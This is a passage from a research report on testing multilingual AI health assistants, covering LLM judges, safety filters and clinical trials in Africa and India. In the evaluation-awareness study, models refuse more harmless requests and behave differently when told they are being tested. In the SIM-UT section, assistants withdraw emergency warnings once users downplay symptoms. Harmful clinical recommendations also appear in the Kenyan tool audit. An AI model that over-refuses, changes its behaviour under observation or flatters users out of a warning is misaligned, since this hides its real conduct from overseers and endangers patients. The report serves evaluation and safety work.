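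In another part of the study, the request was in English but the page was in Igbo or Swahili, and the model had to answer in that language. An automated audit classed only 17.9% of the small models' harmless answers as real refusals. Another 79.2% were unusable or blamed the language. That share falls to 62.5% if vague answers that may have been deliberate don't count as failures. For commercial models, refusals made up more than 80% of harmless answers in both languages. No human checked the audit's labels, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the difference between the small and the commercial models is too large for modest labelling errors to explain.

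A charity can check comprehension cheaply by asking the model to restate each test prompt in English, or another language its staff read well, and having a bilingual speaker mark whether the meaning is right. The same check on ordinary health questions would show whether the model is fit for the service at all.

### How an LLM judge can hide harm

Because human review is expensive, many teams use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's responses. Judges can be least reliable in the languages where they would save the most effort. In the joint government test, for instance, disagreement between the judge and human reviewers varied widely by language.

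*Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026) compared five LLM judges with six clinicians in Rwanda. The questions came from community health workers, and the answers came from language models and other clinicians. The LLM judges and the six clinicians scored the answers from 1 to 5 on eleven criteria, such as agreement with medical consensus and understanding of the local context.

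Claude Opus 4.1 was the best single judge, but it matched the clinicians on only four of the eleven criteria. Combining several judges into a weighted panel raised that to five. GPT-5 graded much more harshly than the clinicians, and Gemini 2.5 Pro much more leniently. Almost every judge gave every answer a perfect score on the risk of demographic bias, although the clinicians saw problems in some.

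Changing the language mattered less than changing the judge. The table shows how much further each judge's average score was from the clinicians' when the judge graded in Kinyarwanda instead of English.

| Judge | Change in distance from clinicians (points on the 1–5 scale) | Direction of the shift in Kinyarwanda |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | +0.24 | more lenient |
| GPT-5 | +0.12 | harsher |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.10 (could be chance) | more lenient |
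| Claude Opus 4.1 | +0.05 | harsher |
| GPT-OSS | −0.13 | harsher |

GPT-OSS moved closer to the clinicians in Kinyarwanda, and the other four judges moved further away. A team therefore can't assume that a judge will err in the same direction in a new language. MedGemma would understate problems in Kinyarwanda answers, while GPT-5 would overstate them.

Even the most expensive LLM judge, Claude, cost about 12 cents per answer in Kinyarwanda, 75 times less than a clinician. The judges also agreed with one another more than the clinicians did. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of judges averaged 0.53, pairs of clinicians 0.32, and a judge paired with a clinician only 0.22. Agreement between two LLM judges is therefore weak evidence that a clinician would agree with them. The clinicians are also an imperfect standard, since they strongly favoured answers written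 by other clinicians. Williams and colleagues gave the judges only simple instructions, and adding Rwandan guidelines or worked examples might have narrowed the gap between judges and clinicians.

### Correcting a judge's count

A judge that is weaker in one language can create a false difference between languages. Suppose that 20% of a model's responses are truly harmful in English, and the same share in Hausa. The judge wrongly flags 5% of the harmless responses in each language, but it catches 90% of the harmful ones in English and only 60% in Hausa.

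- In English, it reports 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.22, or 22% harmful.
- In Hausa, it reports 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.16, or 16% harmful.

The model looks safer in Hausa, although it is equally harmful in both. If *h* is the true share of harmful responses, *s* the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags, then:

reported rate = *h* × *s* + (1 − *h*) × *f*

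Rearranging this gives the true rate:

*h* = (reported rate − *f*) ÷ (*s* − *f*)

For Hausa, that is (0.16 − 0.05) ÷ (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.20, which recovers the correct 20%.

To use the formula, a team needs values of *s* and *f* for the language, and only fluent reviewers can supply them. The reviewers have to read a random sample that includes responses the judge passed as well as ones it flagged. If they read only the flagged ones, they won't find the harm the judge missed.

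The sample must also be large enough to estimate *s* precisely. If 20% of responses are harmful, reviewers need to read about 250 to find 50 harmful ones. If the judge caught 30 of those 50, the 95% interval for *s* runs from about 46 to 72%, and the corrected harm rate could be about 16 to 27%, even before allowing for uncertainty in the other figures. The corrected rate becomes less stable as *s* gets closer to *f*. If the two are equal, the judge's reports carry no information about the harm rate and cannot be corrected.

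The values may also differ by type of harm. A judge that recognises insults may miss a wrong dose, so a health service should calculate *s* separately for dangerous medical errors if it has enough examples.

Few studies measure these values in the languages that need them most. Nawal and colleagues had native speakers regrade 400 responses in each of English, Chinese and Hindi, and their scores exactly matched the judge's 85%, 81% and 78% of the time. For Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, the team relied on machine translation and other models. In a brief, the Frontier Model Forum recommends checking a judge separately in each language before relying on it, but does not propose who should pay for the check.

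### Telling a model that it is being tested

Even a well-translated test with good judges can mislead if the model behaves differently during the test. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) measured how much models' behavior changes when they are told about an evaluation. They tested Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B, Qwen2.5 72B and Sarvam-M, an Indian model built on Mistral, in Hindi, Bengali, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and English.

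Each model received 199 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, each with five different introductions. The plainest introduction only called the model a helpful assistant, and another added that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation. This addition raised refusals of harmful requests by an average of 14.4 percentage points in the Indian languages and 10.6 in English. It also raised refusals of harmless requests from 6.9% to 11.3% in the Indian languages, but by only 1.1 points in English.

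Two of the other introductions help separate the effect of testing from that of monitoring. Both stated that the model's responses would be logged, and one added that a safety team would review them. With that addition, the models' refusal rate for harmful requests was 4.6 points higher, even though it did not mention a test.

When models were explicitly told they were being tested, their refusal rate for harmful requests in the Indian languages rose to match the rate in English. Testing models this way could therefore hide a language gap that ordinary users would still face.

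Subtracting 14.4 points from published refusal rates would be wrong, though, because most benchmark prompts carry no such notice, and the study does not show how often these models recognise a test without one. The notice may also simply remind models to be careful. Garg and colleagues cite English studies that found little effect, including one in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much the same. Their judge was also less reliable in Telugu, where its agreement with a native speaker was 0.56, compared with at least 0.85 in the other Indian languages. Four prompts caused 46 of the 68 disagreements in Telugu, so much of the problem could probably have been fixed once a fluent reader had found it.

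A deployer can reduce the risk by sending test prompts through the same app, with the same standing instructions, as real users' questions. The prompts should be worded as users would write them, without mentioning safety reviews or scoring. On a live service, the deployer should also mark the test messages privately so that nurses don't mistake them for real emergencies.

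## Do safety filters work in these languages?

Deployers who find harmful answers in testing often can't retrain the model, perhaps because they rent it through a company's interface or lack the engineers and data. They can still add a safety filter, a separate model or set of rules that checks messages and blocks harmful ones. Most specialised filters do much worse in African languages than in English. General-purpose models often make better filters, and a small filter trained on suitable data can match a far larger one.

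### Where a filter sits and how it fails

A filter can check the user's message before it reaches the model, the model's answer before it reaches the user, or both. For a health line, checking answers probably matters more, because most questions are harmless but an answer can be dangerous.

A filter can miss harmful content or block harmless content, wherever it sits in the system. Suppose a team tests one on 500 harmful and 500 harmless messages in Hausa, and it misses 100 of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 25 of the harmless ones.

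- Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are harmful: 400 ÷ 425, or 94%.
- Recall is the share of harmful messages that the filter flags: 400 ÷ 500, or 80%.
- F1 combines the two: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 86%.

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low, but it doesn't show which. It also depends on the share of test messages that are harmful. If a live service receives 10,000 messages a day and 100 are harmful, the same filter catches 80 of them and flags 495 harmless ones, so precision falls to 14% and F1 to 24%. Sending flagged messages to a nurse is kinder to users than blocking them, but someone then has to read 575 messages a day.

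A filter that works on users' prompts may also work badly on models' responses. In *SEA-Guard*, Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026) tested Google's ShieldGemma on Southeast Asian cultural topics, using a measure that summarises precision at every level of recall. ShieldGemma scored 75.1 out of 100 on prompts but only 55.2 on responses.

### Filters in African languages

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight specialised filters and seven general-purpose models in ten African languages. The test began with queries that 155 experts, including doctors, teachers and lawyers, had written for a Google project in six African countries. For each query, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules on how an assistant should respond in the query's country. Two other models wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them. Google Translate then put the rules and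 conversations into the ten languages, and each filter or model had to spot the violations.

Fixed filters use categories of harm set during training, while policy filters read the deployer's written rules along with each conversation. The table shows F1 scores for some of the 15 models.

| Model | Type | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
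| NeMoGuard 8B | Fixed | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Fixed | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | Fixed, multilingual | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| DynaGuard 8B | Policy | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | Policy | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | Policy | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | General-purpose | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 671B | General-purpose | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

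Across the 15 models, F1 averaged 83.5% in English, 66.7% when the conversations were in African languages and the rules in English, and 61.7% when both were in African languages. Testing only in English would have overstated performance in African languages by 17 to 22 points.

The fixed filters scored low partly because the test covers violations they weren't designed to detect. A reply that breaks a Kenyan rule on health advice, for example, may not fit any of Llama Guard's categories, in any language. The comparison is fairer for policy filters and general-purpose models, which can use the rules, but most of those also lost 10 points or more.

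Some of the loss probably comes from translation. On an automated quality scale, the Igbo translations averaged 92% for conversations but only 43% for rules. Abdullahi and colleagues discarded any pair of conversation and rules in which either scored below 70%, which left just 98 test conversations in Igbo and 39 in Nyanja. Four native speakers helped set that threshold by checking 20 pairs each. The English scores of 98% suggest that violations written by a language model are easier to spot than real ones.

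Native speakers had a larger role in *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), a newer test in which three speakers of each of ten African languages labelled about 2,000 prompts as safe or unsafe. Each scenario had two harmful prompts and two harmless ones, so a filter couldn't succeed just by reacting to the topic. Random guessing would score about 50% on weighted F1, which averages the scores for safe and unsafe prompts, and nearly half of the specialised filters scored 53.1% or less.

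Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harm, while the other specialised filters tended to flag harmless content. Commercial general-purpose models made far fewer errors of both kinds, and AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, an open model adapted to African languages, scored 90.6%. Models were worse at naming the type of harm, and even the best scored below 60%. A deployer therefore shouldn't rely on the category a filter assigns to decide whether a message goes to a counsellor or a fraud team.

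### Sixty questions about asylum

Refugee services need rules that ordinary filters lack. Harmless-sounding advice, such as to contact one's embassy, can endanger someone who has fled their government. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, an experiment for Mozilla.ai, Pakzad and Nissani tested three filters that accept written policies. They used the same 30 asylum scenarios in English and Farsi, and based the policy on criteria from a human-rated refugee dataset.

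Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small answered every scenario, which produced 180 answers. Each filter graded them twice, once with the policy in English and once in Farsi. A Farsi speaker with experience of refugee issues also graded them.

One filter, FlowJudge, was more lenient than the human reviewer, especially with Farsi answers. The reviewer gave Mistral Small's answers an average of 4.10 out of 5 in English and 3.55 in Farsi. With the English policy, FlowJudge reversed that order, giving them 4.20 in English and 4.65 in Farsi. Another filter, Glider, was stricter than the reviewer by 0.5 to 1.8 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

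Switching the policy's language changed Glider's score by two points or more for 78 of the 180 answers (43%), compared with 3 for FlowJudge. GPT-5-nano, which could only pass or fail an answer, changed its result for about 27 (15%). FlowJudge may have been consistent only because it tends to give high scores. Glider graded everything only once, so chance may explain some of its changes.

Glider's scores were closer to the reviewer's with the English policy in five of six comparisons. In UbuntuGuard, 11 of the 15 models also did better when the policy stayed in English. A deployer should probably start with an English policy, even for conversations in another language, and check whether a translated version does better.

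The filters' explanations were unreliable too. Glider flagged names that did not appear in the answer, and once treated a user as Syrian when the question gave no nationality. FlowJudge wrongly flagged an answer as discouraging medical care. None of the filters could look anything up, so while they may catch a missing warning, they can't be relied on to catch a wrong date. When the models gave inconsistent deadlines for appealing an asylum decision in Italy, FlowJudge still rated an answer factual and fully compliant.

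### Training on local or translated data

Training a filter on more languages can raise its scores sharply, but the source of the data matters. *SEALGuard* (Shan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports an F1 of 98% across English and nine other languages used in Southeast Asia, compared with 64% for Llama Guard 3 8B. Its data came from English prompts run through Google Translate, not from local sources.

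The 98% probably also overstates how well the filter works. In both the training and test data, the harmless prompts all came from one collection and the harmful ones from others, so the filter could have partly learned to tell the collections apart. The results for Llama Guard are more useful to a deployer. Llama Guard caught 59% of ordinary harmful prompts in English and 50% in the other languages, but fewer than 30% of prompts seeking hazardous professional guidance, the category closest to bad medical advice.

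Singapore's government technology agency instead trained a filter on about 26,000 texts, mostly real comments from Singaporean forums (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025, *LionGuard 2*). The filter's average F1 was 80.3% when trained on local comments alone, 45.3% on public English datasets alone, and 81.5% on both.

Adding machine translations to LionGuard 2's training data lowered its score on a Tamil test. A version trained only on comments in Singlish, Singapore's mixed form of English, scored 50.9%. Adding Malay and Tamil translations by GPT-4o-mini reduced the score to 23.1%. Tan and colleagues suspect that the translations lost the toxicity or context of the originals.

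Translated training data helped a great deal in *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA project covering English and eight other languages. A filter trained on English averaged 64.2% F1 across several tests. Training on translated data raised this to 81.7%, and adapting local references added only about one more point. Adding attack examples and stricter quality checks brought the final version to 84.2%.

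The translations may explain the difference. NVIDIA used Google Translate for widely published languages such as French, Hindi and Japanese, which are far better served than Luganda or Ewe. For the final version, it also translated each text back into English and discarded those whose safety label had changed. In UbuntuGuard, the CultureGuard filter's score fell from 86.8% in English to 67.0% when everything was in African languages.

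Tasawong and colleagues tried a third source, having a language model write examples about local food, festivals and politics directly in Southeast Asian languages. Native speakers rated 80% of a sample as high quality, but 8% had both wrong labels and poor writing, and most of these were in Burmese. Synthetic data reduces the need for human writers, but its quality is lowest in the languages the model handles worst.

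### Translating the message before checking it

A deployer can also translate each message into English and then run an unmodified English filter on it. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta, compared this approach with ready-made toxicity filters that work in the original language. Translation did better in 13 of 16 languages, but in only three of seven where the filter had been trained on the same kind of local text.

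Those figures compare the best combination of translator and filter for each language, which a deployer wouldn't know in advance. With one filter used throughout, translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages. The advantage was larger for languages with more web text and better translation, so the method helps least where good filters are scarcest. The tests covered insults and hate speech but not dangerous medical advice.

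Translating live messages for an English filter can help even when translated training data hurts. If a translator softens a threat in the training data, the text keeps its "harmful" label and the filter learns to flag a mild sentence, which affects how it judges every later message. The same mistake in live use affects only one message, and the English filter has learned from real English text with matching labels.

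The translation model can also refuse to translate a message, as Llama 3.1 8B did with some toxic ones, so the filter never receives the content. Further training on translation fixed every refusal that reviewers checked, but it could make detection less accurate in low-resource languages. Deployers that translate messages before filtering them should flag any message the model refuses to translate.

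### Choosing between the remedies

Written rules need no training data, and a deployer can change them in an afternoon. In UbuntuGuard's tests with English rules and African-language conversations, gpt-oss-safeguard 20B scored 84.9% and Llama 3.3 70B 87.6%. These scores aren't directly comparable with SEALGuard's 98% or CultureGuard's 84.2%, because the tests differed in languages, harms and difficulty.

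For a small team, written rules are the best place to start. They can cover dangers that a general filter misses, such as the embassy advice. Pakzad and Nissani recommend including examples of safe and unsafe answers in each language. Translation is a reasonable addition where fluent speakers find it accurate. Training a filter makes more sense for a group of deployers that can share several thousand labelled messages.

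### Mixed languages and speech

Many users mix languages. Lemofouet and colleagues point out that this code-switching is normal in African communities, although safety researchers often treat it as an attack. A filter that treats mixed text as suspicious would block many ordinary messages.

Language models also become less accurate and less safe when a text mixes languages, according to Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026) in *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*. Translating the text first may not solve this, since *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that errors are especially likely in dialect and mixed-language text.

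Filters work better when they are trained on text that mixes languages. On one Singlish test, LionGuard 2 scored 88.1%, compared with 64.0% for OpenAI's moderation service and 60.6% for Llama Guard 4. *BanglaShield* (2026) takes the same approach for Bengali, using training prompts in Bengali script, in Latin letters and mixed with other languages. A filter for a service like PROMPTS would need training examples that mix Swahili, English and Sheng.

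Speech adds another source of error because a text filter checks only the transcript. Transcripts from Jacaranda's voice line contain about one error in every seven words, so the word that made a message urgent may be lost. LionGuard 2's score fell by only 1.5 points when its developers added random typing errors, but a wrong word can change the meaning far more than a misspelt one. Some newer models take audio directly, and *SpeechJBB* (2026) tests both their safety and comprehension when speakers mix languages.

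### Delay and running cost

LionGuard 2 processes about 300 tokens a second on one ordinary processor, so a 50-token question and a 250-token answer would take about a second to check. Checking 15,000 exchanges a day, roughly the volume of PROMPTS, would take just over four hours of processor time, or more if the language needs extra tokens. Retraining takes about a minute, compared with 16 hours on a high-end chip for a version of Llama Guard that performed similarly.

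But LionGuard 2 depends on an OpenAI service to turn each text into numbers. Using it requires paying a fee, connecting to the internet and sending users' messages to an outside company, so it wouldn't suit an offline tool for midwives. Azime and colleagues trained a filter with 270 million parameters that runs without such a service and performs competitively with the 9-billion-parameter ShieldGemma in their ten African languages. At two bytes per parameter, it needs about half a gigabyte of memory, compared with 18 gigabytes for ShieldGemma. The smaller filter had an advantage because it was trained on the same kind of prompts as the test, so a deployer should try it on real messages first.

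Larger policy filters need more computing power, and the rules add text to every check. Pakzad and Nissani ran GPT-5-nano three times, but time and memory limited them to one run each for Glider and FlowJudge. Adding a translation step causes further delay.

Staff time may still be the largest cost. In the earlier example, a nurse spending two minutes on each of the 495 daily false alarms would need more than 16 hours. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 2% would save about 10 of those hours, so a slower or more expensive filter could cost less overall.

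## What have trials and audits of health assistants found?

In Rwanda, language models wrote better answers to health workers' questions than local clinicians did. In Kenya, a trial with nearly 10,000 patients found no clear fall in treatment failures when clinicians had an AI assistant. A study in Nigeria suggests one reason for the difference. Reviewers who saw only written notes thought AI had improved the care plans, while doctors who had examined the same patients saw little or no improvement.

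### Written answers in Rwanda

In December 2024, researchers trained 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts to record questions in Kinyarwanda about typical patients. The workers sent in 7,143 questions. Nurses checked each one and rejected 1,534 because the recording was unclear, the question didn't follow the set format or it lacked the information needed to answer it, which left 5,609. Five models and a group of local doctors and nurses then answered them. *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, published in February 2026, reports experts' scores, from 1 to 5 on eleven measures, for the answers to 524 questions.

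In English, Gemini 2 Flash averaged 4.56, GPT-4o 4.53, o3-mini 4.49, DeepSeek R1 4.16 and Meditron-70B, an open medical model, 3.99. All five outscored the local clinicians, and Gemini beat the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* reached a similar conclusion with written cases from Kenya.

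In Kinyarwanda, Meditron's answers were unusable. The other four models lost an average of 0.15 points and still beat the clinicians. A small average drop can include a few very bad answers. For example, the drop would be the same if one answer in 27 fell from 5 to 1 and the rest stayed the same.

The comparison also favoured the models in some ways. Clinicians wrote shorter answers, so they scored fairly well for leaving out irrelevant material (4.02 for general practitioners) but badly for including everything important (3.38). The questions were also unusually complete, because the researchers had taught the workers to include the patient's age, symptoms and history, and the nurses had instructions to reject questions with too little information. A mother texting at night will often leave out such details. Nobody acted on the answers, so the scores can't show whether patients would have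 benefited.

### Spotting emergencies in India

A service that answers patients directly has to recognise the few messages that need urgent care. Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *MATRI*, describe a maternal health assistant for India, built on GPT-4-Turbo, that tries to catch dangerous symptoms before the model writes anything:

1. The software works out whether the message concerns a pregnancy, a recent birth or a newborn, because the same fever is more dangerous in a newborn.
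2. It searches for explicit danger signs, such as heavy bleeding or a seizure, and ignores them if a word like "no" or "without" comes shortly before.
3. If it finds none, it compares the meaning of the message with 22 descriptions of emergency symptoms. A close match counts as an emergency and a looser one as a reason to seek care the same day.
4. Messages caught at either step receive a fixed reply written by experts. The rest go to the language model, which answers using passages from medical guidelines.

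In a March 2026 test with 150 messages based on expert-written patient profiles, the system caught 78 of 90 urgent cases and raised false alarms on 9 of the other 60. It caught 95.6% of cases that needed help immediately and 77.8% of those that needed it the same day. It caught similar shares of urgent cases in English (86.7%), Hindi (88.0%) and Assamese (87.0%).

There is less evidence from real messages. Of 781 messages that women sent, only 17 triggered a fixed reply. Experts agreed with all four emergency replies, but found that the system had wrongly refused one of two other possible crises as outside its scope. They checked routing only for those 17 messages, so they could not count any emergencies the system missed among the other 764. They also reviewed 59 answers written by the model and found no serious safety problems, though the true rate could still be up to about 6%.

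The fixed replies also existed only in English at first, so a woman who wrote in Assamese about heavy bleeding would have received the most important message in English. Jha and colleagues noticed this when an LLM judge marked the system down for language mismatch, and concluded that the replies needed local versions. In a randomised WhatsApp pilot, MATRI users sent 1.57 times as many substantive messages as users of an older type of chatbot. This shows that women use MATRI more than the older chatbot, but doesn't show that its advice is safe.

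Nurses at Noora Health, a non-profit organisation, answer over 50,000 medical questions a month on WhatsApp, mostly from families who have recently left hospital. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the service picks out emergencies for the nurses. Gemini 2.5 Flash translates each message into English and lists the symptoms, and a set of rules written by clinicians determines whether they are an emergency. For instance, a baby moving less than usual counts as an emergency in the second or third trimester but not in the first.

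On 427 real messages that the developers had set aside for testing, the system caught 81% of 147 emergencies and missed 28. The version it replaced, in which the model made the decision from a list of danger signs, caught 56.5% and missed 64. Most of the gain came from writing down the clinicians' rules, since a model that received the same rules and made the decision itself caught 83.7%. The advantage of separating the steps is that staff can find the cause of a mistake. In one case, the system missed a pregnant woman's dangerously high blood pressure because the relevant rule covered only women already registered as high-risk.

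| Language | Emergencies in the test | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu | 23 | 87% | 74–100% |
| Hindi | 45 | 82% | 71–93% |
| English | 31 | 77% | 61–90% |
| Kannada | 13 | 77% | 54–100% |
| Marathi | 16 | 75% | 50–94% |
| Punjabi | 11 | 73% | 45–100% |

English has no visible advantage here, but the samples are too small to rule out a substantial gap in either direction. Most users type Indian languages in Latin letters, which can make the task harder. Jagga and colleagues cite an earlier study in which Latin script lowered models' F1 scores by up to 24 points.

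Since June 2026, the system has sorted 152,421 live messages and flagged 18.7% as emergencies, compared with about 0.5% of MATRI's real messages. The two services have different users and define emergencies differently, but the gap is large enough to justify checking the messages that MATRI did not flag. Noora's nurses marked 17.8% of alerts as false, whereas 38% were false in the clinicians' test. Live messages may be easier to sort, or busy nurses may leave some wrong alerts uncorrected. The nurses also report that missed emergencies have not increased, but they may leave some of those unreported too. Noora has no results on patients' health yet and plans a randomised trial.

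### When users play down their symptoms

Even a system that recognises an emergency may change its advice later in the conversation. *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) tested three WhatsApp health assistants with simulated users played by a language model. The assistants coached women with diabetes in Kenya, supported teachers and parents on children's hearing in South Africa, and screened people for a breathing programme in India. Each ran on MedGemma, Google's open medical model, and on either ChatGPT or Claude. Local staff checked that the simulated users wrote and behaved like real ones.

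The assistants often gave the right warning first and withdrew it when the user made light of the symptom. One agreed that reduced fetal movement at 32 weeks could be normal after the user said babies sleep a lot. The Kenyan service initially kept its warning in only two of nine such conversations. Patients have ordinary reasons to play down a symptom, such as the cost of a taxi or a lost day's pay. Single-question tests like the Rwandan one can't detect this failure. User ratings may not detect it either, because someone who wants reassurance will probably be pleased to get it.

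Some failures came from the software around the model. A "thanks" or "sawa" (Swahili for "okay") could end a conversation while an urgent concern was unresolved. In another case, the software returned a user to the main menu after flagging a concern, so her next message, about voices telling her to harm her baby, reached neither the model nor a person. Changing the model's instructions did not fix these faults, so the developers had to change the software.

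In India, MedGemma handled English correctly but missed important details in Hindi and mixed Hindi-English, such as a doctor's order to rest. Across both models, the Indian assistant at first admitted 18 simulated users to the exercise programme, four of them unsafely. After changes to its instructions, it admitted 14, all of them suitable.

In the last round in Kenya, the assistant kept its warning in every conversation where the user played down symptoms. The improvement is encouraging but probably overstated, because the developers had revised the assistants in response to earlier failures. They also added scenarios between rounds, and a memory fault affected the first three Kenyan rounds. The same version of Claude played the users and graded the conversations. In South Africa, even the revised assistant never advised more than a visit to a "clinic or pharmacy soon" for a child with possible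 meningitis. Still, a small deployer could run this kind of test before launch, since it needs only a WhatsApp number and a few hours per round.

### What reached the notes in Kenya

In Kenya, Penda Health introduced a language model in 16 primary care clinics for clinicians, not patients, to use. In the early version of the tool, called AI Consult, clinicians pressed a button to send their notes to GPT-4 and chose the kind of feedback they wanted, according to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had doctors review 1,469 records from July to September 2024.

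The advice matched local guidelines in 99% of records, and invented or misread facts appeared in 3.4%. But the doctors found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations reached the clinicians' final notes. In 118 records, the tool helped remove a risk from the clinician's first draft.

Subtracting 67 from 118 would not give the net benefit, because the counts don't measure how serious each risk was. The published figures are also inconsistent: the paper gives the 118 cases as 12.1% of the records that clinicians amended, but they amended 552 records, and 12.1% of 552 is about 67. If only 67 of the 118 cases involved an amended note, harmful advice was added to the notes about as often as a risk was removed.

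A later study at the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Those figures also come from reviewers who read the records and could not know if a clinician had missed a symptom or not written it down.

### Doctors who had seen the patient

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tried to avoid this problem at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. From January to May 2025, 21 community health workers examined 660 patients and wrote a care plan for each. A language model commented on the plan, and the worker could then revise it. A doctor independently examined the same patient, provided the actual treatment, and later judged both versions of the plan without being told which one had used AI. A labelling error early in the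 study reduced the blinded comparisons to 491 patients.

With the AI's advice, the health workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients, and they said the model had helped them give better care in 95% of cases. But the doctors found that the advice lowered the share of plans with at least one error by only 0.9 percentage points from 64%, which could easily be chance. The share of plans with a missing medicine fell by 2.5 points from 38.3%, while the number of tests the doctors considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

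With AI advice, workers ordered fewer unnecessary laboratory tests for malaria but more for anaemia and urinary infections. They did not find significantly more true cases of any of the three.

Three academic doctors then reviewed the notes of 59 of these patients without examining them, and two of the three rated each case. They judged that AI advice had cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points, from 63%. For the same patients, the doctors who had examined them saw a fall of 4 points, from 93%, which could be due to chance. Much of the disagreement concerned high blood pressure, and the academics may have been right in some cases because they had more training in its long-term risks. The 59 cases were also unusual because the researchers chose ones with serious errors or large changes. But the result is a reason for caution about any study that relies only on written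 records, including those from Rwanda and Kenya.

The study also tested the common assumption that health workers will filter out bad advice. The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and workers followed about a third. They were only slightly more likely than chance to pick the recommendations that brought their plan closer to the doctor's.

### A trial that followed patients

The Kenyan team then ran a randomised trial to measure what happened to patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which ran from April to July 2025 at the same 16 clinics. By then the tool used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o and checked notes automatically, showing a green, yellow or red signal. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor,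 to use the records system with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients.

Researchers telephoned patients after 3 and 14 days. Treatment failure meant that a patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned emergency or hospital care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. A panel of doctors decided which cases counted as failures without knowing whether the clinician had used the tool.

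Failures occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%), but after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). Because the interval includes 1, the trial did not establish a difference in either direction.

The raw and adjusted figures can disagree because the two groups of patients were unevenly spread across clinics. The researchers had randomised clinicians, not patients. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows what this can do:

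| Clinic | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 24 of 800 (3.0%) | 8 of 200 (4.0%) |
| Healthier patients | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 8 of 800 (1.0%) |
| Both together | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) |

The tool does better in each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients attended the clinic where failures were common anyway. The trial's model corrects for this by giving each clinic and clinician a separate starting level:

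log-odds of failure = *a* + *b* × tool + clinic effect + clinician effect

Here, "tool" is 1 for patients whose clinician had the tool and 0 for the others. The adjusted odds ratio is *e* to the power *b*, which mostly reflects comparisons between similar settings. Differences between clinics are a likely explanation for the reversal in Kenya, since the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. These 14 estimates are not independent, though, because the model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

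Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure was the decrease in the adjusted odds of treatment failure, but the actual number of failures was slightly higher with the tool.

### What the null result rules out

The researchers planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, but the result makes a benefit that large unlikely. The result is compatible with anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher odds. Using a separate model, the researchers estimate a range from 13 fewer failures to 1 more per 1,000 patients, which doesn't convert exactly into the odds ratio.

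Under the trial's planning assumptions, detecting a smaller fall, from 2.0% to 1.5%, would take roughly 40,000 patients. Detecting differences in outcomes such as death takes even larger trials. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

Reviewers judged that the tool had caused none of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions during the study. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out rare harms. When a harm occurs in none of *n* patients, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, which for 4,693 patients is roughly one in 1,600, even if the reviewers identified every cause correctly. A service with 15,000 users a day could have nine or ten such cases daily and still be consistent with the trial. For death or hospital admission from any cause, the adjusted odds with the tool could have been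 anywhere from 70% lower to almost double. The paper calls the assistance safe in its summary, but its discussion warns against reading the results as proof that care with the tool is as safe as care without it.

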